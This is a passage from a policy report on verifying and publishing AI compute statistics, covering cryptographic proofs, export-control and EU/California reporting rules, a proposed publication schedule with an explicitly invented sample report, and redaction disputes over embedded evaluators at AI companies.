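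Frankle and colleagues tested the design on a single computer with 16 processor cores, using random data. When 300 simulated judges shared the work equally, adding up their figures took nearly eight minutes. When the twelve appeals courts did the work instead, adding up figures for 1,000 judges, slightly more than the whole federal judiciary, took less than 20 seconds. That excludes the time needed to deliver the shares. Answering more complicated questions, such as how many courts had issued more than ten orders to Google, took tens of minutes in the larger tests.

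The proofs took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create and at most about a third of a second to check. That is fast enough for statistics published once or twice a year. The tests did not involve real courts or networks, so they show little about how hard it would be to get hundreds of judges to use the system correctly.

The setup also requires some trust, because anyone who kept the secret random numbers used to create the proof system could later produce convincing proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the numbers together, so that the system is safe if at least one of them destroys its part.

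### Activities that never reach the ledger

The most serious limit is that no proof can show the ledger is complete. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make people record what they do. Their design relies partly on the police and the company checking each other. A company that receives a request with no matching entry can tell the judge. If the two collude, neither posts anything, and the design relies on the judge to check the ledger when the evidence reaches court. That is a weak safeguard for intelligence surveillance, which seldom leads to a trial. The design also assumes that judges enter correct numbers, so the national total depends on their honesty.

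An agency can also leave out an activity without lying, as the FBI did with its filter searches. With these tools, the FBI could have published a valid proof that its total matched every logged search, and the total would still have been incomplete. The proof might even have made readers trust the total more. Frankle and colleagues suggest using the design for the FISA court, where it could provide proofs of "documented compliance", which would cover only the activity that was documented.

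### What auditors can find

People with access can notice that something is missing. Justice Department lawyers discovered the FBI's filter by watching agents work, and British inspectors learned of the Foreign Office's withheld documents from other papers that mentioned them. An auditor can compare an agency's log with a company's list of the requests it received. An inspector general, the internal watchdog of an American government department, can ask staff what they do that the system does not record.

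But readers then have to trust the auditor, who depends on what officials disclose. MI5 gave its overseer false information, and the Justice Department's inspector general did not recheck individual FBI searches. Anyone can check a cryptographic proof, including people who trust neither the agency nor its overseer.

Auditors rarely have time to read every record, so they often take samples. If 200 of an agency's 10,000 records show a violation, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only five do, the chance is about 7%. A sample of any size will miss searches that left no record.

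Commitments could make sampling more reliable with little extra work. If an agency had to commit to all its records before the auditor chose which ones to read, it could not alter the embarrassing ones after learning of the choice. This needs neither zero-knowledge proofs nor multiparty computation, and it is probably the easiest part of these proposals to adopt.

### Pay statistics in Boston

The federal courts do not appear to have adopted the 2018 design, but multiparty computation is already used regularly for pay statistics. Every two years, employers in Greater Boston submit encrypted payroll data so that gender and racial pay gaps can be measured, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis*. One round covered 156,000 employees, 14% of the area's workforce, according to Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps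 with Data Science*. The university built the software, which Massachusetts employers can now use to comply with a state law on pay data. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close* says officials and researchers see only aggregate figures.

This is encouraging for compute reporting, because many of these companies were also reluctant to disclose sensitive information. But the Boston system mainly solves the employers' problem of whom to trust with their data. Readers cannot tell from the calculation alone whether an employer submitted the correct payroll data.

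Official statisticians are moving more slowly. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, began a project in April 2024 to let organisations calculate joint statistics without exchanging data. Its contractor, Cybernetica, has delivered a full specification and a small prototype, but not a working service. *JOCONDE MPCaaS* (Talviste, 2025), a presentation on the project, described multiparty computation as hard to deploy and dependent on specialist skills.

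### Proofs about AI training

Laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute rely on developers to report their own totals. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to check those totals. Before training, the developer would publish commitments to its data, its starting model and its training procedure. During training, it would keep publishing commitments to intermediate results, while a device installed by the auditor recorded fingerprints of the traffic between machines. The auditor would then choose steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that the committed procedure had produced them.

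Each proof would also update a running count of operations and show that the count was still below a limit declared at the start. The public could learn that a training run had stayed under the limit without learning the model's design. If a developer had falsified 1% of the results in a calculation, checking 4,605 results chosen at random would almost certainly reveal it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the extra work during training would cost 2% to 10% of a $100 million budget. Earlier methods would have multiplied the cost of training by roughly 500,000. But nobody has built the system. The researchers expect a proof of concept to take about three years, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, or models that use only some of their parts for each word. Both are increasingly important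 in the most capable systems.

Proving what a finished model does is also expensive. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs, and judged them far too expensive for commercial use with the largest models. In November, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still described creating the proofs as the main expense, although checking them costs little.

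Computing totals are easier to check than surveillance totals because a chip can perform only so many operations in a month. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre proves what each of its jobs was and shows that together they account for its full capacity. If the jobs and any idle time add up to 97% of capacity, at most 3% is left for hidden work. The FBI's search count had no comparable upper limit, so outsiders could not have detected missing searches this way.

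The check works only for data centres that the auditor knows about. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a developer could train a model in a secret facility or one without the special hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI machines, excludes undeclared computers.

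*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes combining cryptography with human checks. Devices on a data centre's network would produce cryptographic commitments to everything its machines did, and auditors would later examine random samples in a secure room. Guards and inspectors would check that nobody had rewired the equipment. Cankaya doubts that a verified total of training compute would be enough to catch a government cheating on a treaty, because it shows too little about what the machines were doing. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that a country could build secret data centres. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

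## What do governments collect about computing power, and what do they publish?

As of December 2026, the US government has no general rule requiring AI developers to report their training runs or computing clusters. An executive order required such reports for less than 15 months, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government still learns a good deal about chips from export controls, the rules on which goods companies may send abroad and to whom. The European Union requires developers to notify it of very large models, and California collects reports of safety incidents.

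These are the main rules in force.

| Rule | Who reports | What stays secret | What the public gets | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Chip exporters, some chip factories, and data centre owners who need a licence | Individual licence applications and decisions | Totals for licences, checks and penalties, and the names of offenders | Yearly |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Trade secrets, which can include compute figures | A list of the models | No fixed schedule |
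| EU energy efficiency rules | Data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | Figures for each site | Totals by country and for the whole EU | Yearly |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Individual incident reports | An anonymised summary of incidents | Yearly from 2027 |

### The American reporting duty that ended

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies also had to report the results of safety tests and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from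 industry.

The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second to report its location and total computing power. That threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the numerical precision developers commonly used for training. The order did not require the department to publish anything, even a count of the reports it received.

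In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a rule that would turn the duty into a quarterly report. Companies would have told BIS about training runs and clusters planned for the next six months, then answered follow-up questions. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to cross the thresholds, so publishing even a national total would have required care to avoid revealing individual companies' answers. The Defense Production Act would have kept those answers confidential. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before BIS had finalized the rule.

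A separate proposal, from January 2024, would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the Commerce Department when a customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished this rule either when Biden left office. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training, but not for the identity checks, which rested on an older order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

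Members of Congress have proposed new duties since then. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification and to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to give information to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy.

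### Reports about chips sent abroad

The Biden administration's last attempt to collect information about compute was through export controls. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, providers could have raised their caps by meeting security standards and accepting strict reporting rules. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In March 2026 the Trump administration withdrew a planned chip export rule before publishing it, and a former official told Freifeld (2026) that this probably reflected internal disagreement.

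BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same document contains the most important new American rule on compute, which concerns a gap BIS had created. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

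Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If the data centre starts renting to such customers later, its owner or operator may need the licence instead. Compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

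BIS measures the volume in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The threshold is 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100 chips, less than a hundredth of the cluster size in the 2023 order. The chips can be in one data centre or spread over several that work as a single system. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

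The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter or whoever transfers the chips reports them to BIS. BIS should therefore receive a report when an American cloud company equips a data centre in Malaysia, and a licence application when a Malaysian company does.

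Two earlier rules give BIS more information. Since January 2026, companies applying for advanced chip licences under a new policy have had to list any remote users who are based in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and several other places (Federal Register, 2026). A January 2025 rule for chip factories was meant to improve reporting on newer customers who might pose a higher risk of diversion (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). It requires quarterly reports on chip designers that have only provisional approval (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*).

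Even together, these rules give BIS only partial information. It learns about shipments to certain destinations and customers, but a shipment to a Japanese company in Japan generally needs no licence. Export controls also do not cover chips that American companies install in the United States, where the leading American developers do much of their training.

The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would widen BIS's powers by letting it directly regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. The bill was not yet law when Latham & Watkins, another law firm, analysed it in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

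### Why licences are secret

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licence applications and decisions from public disclosure unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Exporters have good reason to want this protection, because an application can reveal a company's customers, prices and plans. But the exemption also prevents outsiders, in most cases, from knowing whether BIS has let a particular company buy chips.

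In August 2025 Congress required BIS to share more of this information with legislators. Under the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), the Commerce Secretary must report every year to one committee in each chamber. For each application, the report must name the exporter and buyer, describe the item, estimate its value and give the decision. It must also give the date, place and result of end-use checks, in which officials find out whether goods are where they should be and who is using them. The first report was due by 19 August 2026.

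These reports are exempt from public disclosure, except for "aggregate statistics". The exception removes one obstacle to publishing the statistics, but the Act does not require anyone to publish them. BIS must also leave out anything that could jeopardise an investigation.

The Act covers only buyers who are both in a country under a US arms embargo and on one of two official lists. The better known list, the Entity List, names organisations that generally cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. The Act does not cover a Malaysian data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company.

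Congress could already request all this information, as the law firm Akin points out in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. It now receives the information without asking, which matters because legislators cannot ask about a decision they have never heard of. Some exporters may see this reporting as a risk. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) includes a warning that suing after a leak would come too late to save a company's reputation.

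### What BIS publishes each year

BIS does publish some totals. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, gives figures on licences, end-use checks and enforcement, but hardly any of them are specific to AI chips.

BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, taking 62 days on average, compared with 60 in 2024. The total covers every kind of controlled product. BIS does not say how many applications it approved, so readers cannot tell whether licensing became stricter.

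Only one count in the report concerns strictness. BIS writes that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, while BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The first figure covers four years and averages nearly 400 licences per nine months, so the rate fell by about 96%. But a licence can cover one machine or thousands, so nobody can tell how much trade stopped without knowing the value of the goods.

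BIS adds that most of the 2,100 licences were for Huawei and SMIC, two Chinese technology companies. This detail comes from confidential applications and supports the current administration's criticism of its predecessor. Officials can evidently release such details when they want to, which makes it harder to argue that similar totals for today's licences would be too sensitive.

Administrative penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, mostly because of one $95 million case against the chip design software company Cadence. Without it, the 2025 total would have been about $13 million. BIS presents the increase as proof of much stronger enforcement. Large cases can still deter other companies, and BIS has since fined Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, $252 million. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) also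 describes penalties as rising, and notes that pending legislation could raise them further.

It is also unclear which period BIS's figure for administrative penalties covers. BIS gives $108 million for the calendar year and $108,070,105 for the fiscal year, although the two periods differ by three months at each end. Its totals for criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution differ: $216 million for the calendar year and about $171 million for the fiscal year. Administrative penalties in the two October–December quarters may have been nearly equal, or BIS may have used one figure for both periods.

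The total of 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025 is even less informative about chips. BIS lists each case, which is more than most agencies do, but the list includes people who smuggled guns to Mexico, sent drones there to help drug traffickers, and filed false papers for stolen cars. To find out how many cases involved advanced chips, a reader has to go through the list and count them.

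BIS also completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Of these, 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence and 1,786 after the goods had been shipped. BIS does not publish how many checks found a problem, or how many concerned chips. The yearly report to the two committees must include the results, but only for buyers on the lists.

### The European Union's list of models

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to decide which developers must notify the European Commission. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 2023. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and include the information needed to show this. Since 2 August 2025, such developers have also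 had to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*).

*Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. Another article requires officials to protect the same kinds of information when they apply the Act. The Act sets no deadline for the first list and does not require it to include compute figures.

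Such a list would not quite match a list of models above 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the Commission can also designate smaller models for other reasons, such as the number of users or how autonomously they act. Developers can ask for a designation to be reassessed after six months. So if the list grew by five models in a year, a reader could not be sure that five more had crossed the compute threshold.

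The EU collects information on data centres under separate rules on energy efficiency. Sites whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts must report data such as their electricity and water use every year. The EU publishes totals for each country and for the EU as a whole, but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The totals do not separate AI from other computing, so they can't show how much of Europe's capacity developers use to train AI.

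### California's incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses compute to decide who must report. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. But the reports are about safety, and the law does not require developers to tell the state how much compute they used.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The largest developers also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts all these reports from the state's public records law.

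Every year, the office must send the governor and the legislature an anonymised, aggregated report on the incidents. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the entry in California's register of official reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that another law prohibits it from releasing. CalMatters (2025) noted that readers will not learn which models were involved.

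The count could also miss incidents because it covers only those the office has reviewed. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. The state can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require any reports to be sent to California. If it did so, the yearly count could fall even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

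The definition of an incident matters even more. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Under the final law, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The first report could therefore show zero incidents even if someone had stolen a model.

### What outsiders can estimate

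None of these governments publishes a figure for how much compute the leading AI companies have. The best public numbers come from outsiders, who do not need anyone's confidential reports because a large data centre is hard to hide. (The Energy Information Administration's proposed survey would add official figures on data centres.)

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates the size of the largest AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the researchers can roughly estimate how much power a building can use from the number and size of the cooling fans on its roof. They can then use the power to estimate the number of chips.

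A 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, some of them at Epoch AI, shows how the number of chips at a site can be roughly estimated from its power demand. It listed xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, the largest known AI supercomputer at the time, with 200,000 chips and a power demand of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a 150-megawatt site could run 100,000 chips, but it could run only 75,000 if each needed 2 kilowatts. An outsider who guessed the wrong type of chip could therefore misjudge the number of chips considerably, and the error in computing power could be even larger because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

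The study covered about 500 systems but, by its own estimate, only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15%. The worldwide shares could be different if Chinese companies disclose less about their systems or if the dataset omits many smaller sites.

Epoch AI also estimates how much compute developers used to train particular models. When a developer has disclosed the number of chips and the length of the training run, the researchers multiply these by the chips' speed and by the share of that speed the developer probably achieved. When it has disclosed less, they infer the compute from other evidence, such as the model's performance. By June 2025 they had identified more than 30 models they believed exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

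These estimates are most reliable for large buildings and least reliable for how the chips inside them are used. A satellite image can show that a company has added a cooling plant, but not which customers rent the chips or whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Officials can demand that information, but a company that wants to evade the rules has the most reason to hide it.

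## Which compute figures could be published?

Satellite images give outsiders a rough idea of how many chips a data centre holds, but they don't show how officials oversee it. A government that collected compute reports would know how many companies filed on time, how often it demanded customers' records and how many violations it found. It could publish many of these numbers without exposing a company or helping anyone evade the rules.

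### What researchers have proposed

Much of the research on compute reporting concerns what companies should tell officials. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's compute to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year. A provider would multiply a chip's peak speed by the number of chips, the number of seconds they ran and the share of the peak speed they reached. If a customer ran 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip averaged 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the provider would report about 10²⁴ operations. It would also check the total against the hours it had billed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would go further and make providers refuse large amounts of compute to customers whose identity they had not verified.

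*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) left open whether anyone else should see such reports, because companies would have to balance openness with commercial secrecy, and government laboratories might have to balance it with security. Researchers have since asked developers to publish more about themselves. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives developers credit for disclosing the compute they used to build a model, to one significant figure, such as 5 × 10²⁵ operations. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposes regular public reports modelled on those of social media companies.

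The schedule below is this report's own analysis of what a government could publish. The twice-yearly cloud reports and the idea of coarse compute figures come from these proposals. Most of the rest is based on what has worked and failed in surveillance and business statistics.

### A publication schedule

The schedule assumes a regulator that receives compute reports, inspects data centres and sends record requests to cloud providers. An independent official must approve each request, and an overseer similar to IPCO can see everything. "Yearly" means published within four months of the end of the year.

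| Figure | Unit of count | Detail and delay | What an evader learns | What a rival learns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that report | Company, including subsidiaries | Exact, with developers and cloud providers separate; yearly | Almost nothing | Whether a newcomer has crossed the threshold | Publish |
| Reports due, late and missing | One required report | Exact; yearly | How often companies miss deadlines | Very little | Publish |
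| Total compute of developers, and of cloud providers | Operations | Wide bands; one year later than the other figures | Almost nothing | The rough size of the industry | Publish in bands and late |
| Compute of each developer or cloud customer | Operations | None | Which projects officials know about | A competitor's budget and plans | Overseer only |
| Record requests issued | One request to one provider | Exact national total; yearly | How often officials use the power | The combined total for the other providers | Publish |
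| Customers affected | One customer, however many accounts | Exact national total; yearly | The rough odds of attracting attention | The combined total for the other providers | Publish |
| Requests refused | One application that the approving official turned down | Exact; yearly | Almost nothing | Nothing | Publish |
| Requests with a secrecy order | One request | Bands; yearly | Almost nothing | Possibly the largest provider's figure | Publish in bands |
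| Challenges and their results | One challenge by a provider or customer | Three-year totals | Whether anyone resists | Possibly who objected | Publish late |
| Record requests to each provider | One request | None | Which provider to choose | A competitor's figure | Overseer only |
| Inspections | One visit to one site | Exact national total; yearly | The average chance of a visit | Nothing | Publish |
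| Inspections by size or type of site | One visit to one site | None | Where inspectors seldom go | Very little | Overseer only |
| Investigations opened and closed | One suspected breach by one company | Exact; yearly | How quickly officials act | That officials suspect someone | Publish |
| Violations by type | One breach of one rule | Yearly, merging types with fewer than three cases | Which breaches officials notice | Possibly the offender | Publish, with small types merged |
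| Penalties | One final penalty | Company, rule and amount; as soon as it is final | The price of getting caught | The offender's name | Publish |
| Errors by officials | One breach of the monitoring rules | Exact, by type; yearly | Very little, without technical details | Very little | Publish |

### Compute reports

The number of missing reports covers only companies that officials know about. The regulator could partly make up for this by publishing how many companies began reporting only after officials contacted them. If that number stayed at zero for years, it would mean that either every company was complying or officials were not looking for those that weren't.

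Compute totals are the hardest to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to share publicly. That sensitivity may fade with time. In a copyright case against Anthropic, the judge refused to seal the number of words the company had used to train its models, partly because "at this point the number is stale" (*Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026)). But the judge also thought the number mattered to the case, and it concerned training data instead of compute, so the ruling only weakly supports publishing compute totals a year late.

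The regulator should also publish on a fixed date, because rivals could work out when to expect a new model if a notice appeared each time a developer began a large training run. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated periodically, regardless of companies' public release dates.

The bands for compute could run from 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁷ operations, from 3 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, and so on. If total compute tripled every year, it would move up roughly one band a year, so readers could follow the growth without knowing the exact total.

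### Record requests

As with the 212 American applications for business records, one request can cover one customer or thousands, so the number of customers affected matters more than the number of requests. The customer count should include everyone whose records a provider handed over, including people officials weren't investigating.

The number of refusals shows whether the approval step ever stops a request. The regulator can publish that number only if it records the applications it turns down. The FBI keeps no such record for its most sensitive searches.

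Readers need to know how many requests came with a secrecy order before they can take a small number of challenges as a sign that customers are content. The three-year totals for challenges should cover separate periods, because overlapping periods are a weakness of CFIUS's tables.

Figures for each provider should go only to the overseer, since they would help an evader choose between providers.

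### Enforcement

The total number of inspections shows whether anyone checks what companies report. The number of violations found matters as much, because a regulator that inspects often and finds nothing may be inspecting badly.

A penalty deters other companies only if they hear about it, so the regulator should name the offender once the penalty is final, as FinCEN does. However, the notice can also reveal the offender's total compute. If it stated that a developer had left out 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a third of its total, anyone could calculate that the total was 6 × 10²⁶.

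Merging small numbers protects companies from identification, but the regulator should not merge the numbers for officials' own mistakes. If officials broke a monitoring rule once, it should publish a count of one.

### An invented annual report

Suppose six developers report every quarter and four cloud providers report twice a year, which makes 32 reports a year. The overseer sees the figures in the middle column, and the public sees those on the right.

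| Figure | Regulator's records | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Developers; cloud providers | 6; 4 | 6; 4 |
| Reports due; late; missing | 32; 2; 0 | 32; 2; 0 |
| Training compute | 8 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, a year later |
| Training compute for biological models only | 10²⁶ | Merged into the total |
| Compute rented to large customers | 6 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹, a year later |
| Record requests refused; issued | 10; 120 | 10; 120 |
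| Customers affected | 250 | 250 |
| Requests with a secrecy order | 90 | 50–99 |
| Requests without a secrecy order | 30 | Withheld |
| Challenges | 2 | Held for the three-year total |
| Inspections | 12 | 12 |
| Inspections at developers' sites; at cloud providers' sites | 2; 10 | Withheld |
| Investigations opened; closed | 9; 8 | 9; 8 |
| Violations | 5 | 5 |
| Understated compute | 1 | 1 |
| Late or incomplete reports; unverified customers | 3; 1 | Merged: 4 |
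| Penalties | 1 | Developer D's name, the rule it broke and the amount |
| Errors by officials | 4 | 4, with an explanation |

Only one developer trained biological models, so the regulator must withhold both the figure for them and any exact total for the other models.

In units of 10²⁶ operations, the six developers used 36, 24, 10, 6, 3 and 1. The exact total of 80 would pass the p% rule with *p* set at 10, because the four smallest developers account for 20 and the rule requires at least 3.6. But if the second-largest developer knew the combined compute of those four to within 10%, perhaps from published estimates of individual training runs, it could work out that the largest had used between 34 and 38. Rounding the total to one significant figure, the precision that the *Transparency Index* asks of developers, would widen the range to between 29 and 43. With the published band, the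 second-largest developer could conclude only that the largest had used no more than 58.

The cloud providers' compute has to be published as a band even without such knowledge. The four providers rented out 32, 25, 2 and 1, in units of 10²⁷ operations. The two smallest add up to 3, just under the minimum of 3.2, so the exact total fails the test. The regulator can't solve this by adding the figure to the developers' total, because the sum would count training on rented chips twice.

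The providers received 70, 36, 10 and 4 record requests, and the total of 120 passes the test. The total number of customers also passes if the providers' figures are 150, 80, 15 and 5. The total number of requests with secrecy orders fails. The providers received 60, 27, 2 and 1 of these, so the second-largest could subtract its 27 from the total of 90 and estimate the largest provider's number at 63, which is only 5% too high. If the regulator instead publishes the band of 50 to 99, the upper limit that the second-largest can calculate for the largest provider is 72. The regulator must then also withhold the number of requests without secrecy orders, which is 30, and any exact percentage, because readers could combine either with the total of 120 to calculate the 90.

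Developer D's violation, understating its compute, can have its own line because the penalty notice has already made it public. Only one cloud provider failed to verify a customer, and it was not penalized. If people heard that inspectors had visited one of the four providers, a separate line for this case would probably identify the provider. The regulator therefore merges the case with the three late or incomplete reports.

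### Decisions that interpret the rules

Some of the most important information is the rules for counting compute, rather than the figures themselves. Suppose a developer must report once it has used 10²⁶ operations to build a model. It used 7 × 10²⁵ in the final training run and another 5 × 10²⁵ in failed runs and experiments. Whether it has to report depends on whether the regulator counts only the final run. The *Transparency Index* asks developers to make clear which of these their own figures include. If a regulator secretly started counting only the final run, the number of reports could fall and readers might think that developers had become less active.

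The regulator should publish decisions that interpret the law, with company names and confidential figures removed. BIS's old position that renting out chips was not an export shows how much can depend on one interpretation. The deadline for publication should run from the date of the decision, unlike the American 180-day deadline for court opinions, which starts only when officials begin their review. The regulator could publish the date and the legal question immediately, so that readers would know if the full decision was overdue.

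The other written document should be the overseer's account of errors. In the invented report, officials made four errors. They named the wrong customer in two record requests, sent another request before anyone had approved it, and sent a developer's compute report to a department that had no right to see it. The last error could harm the developer far more than the other three harmed anyone, but each counts as one in the table. The overseer should explain how each error was discovered, whom it harmed and what has changed since. It should also describe any monitoring that officials carry out but do not count, since even the most detailed table would have omitted the FBI's uncounted searches.

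### Who may redact?

In British and American surveillance oversight, the executive branch, whose conduct is under review, decides what to remove from these documents.

In 2026, AI companies began to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company and can see some of its internal models and documents. Under these agreements, the company can ask for redactions or make them itself. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property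 can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

Two days after that report, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions.

A company can remove a great deal from a report even without a veto. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it printed a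 table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR disagreed with Anthropic in public despite the right to redact. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers of the assessment still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement.

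On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He pointed out that the committee could read the material in private, so the need to keep it from competitors did not justify withholding it from the committee. If the company objected that committees sometimes leak, strict handling rules could address that risk.

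OpenAI's terms are stricter in one respect. OpenAI chose four organisations for its pilot (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents it from publishing any results about such models (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI can also request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is inside the organisation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

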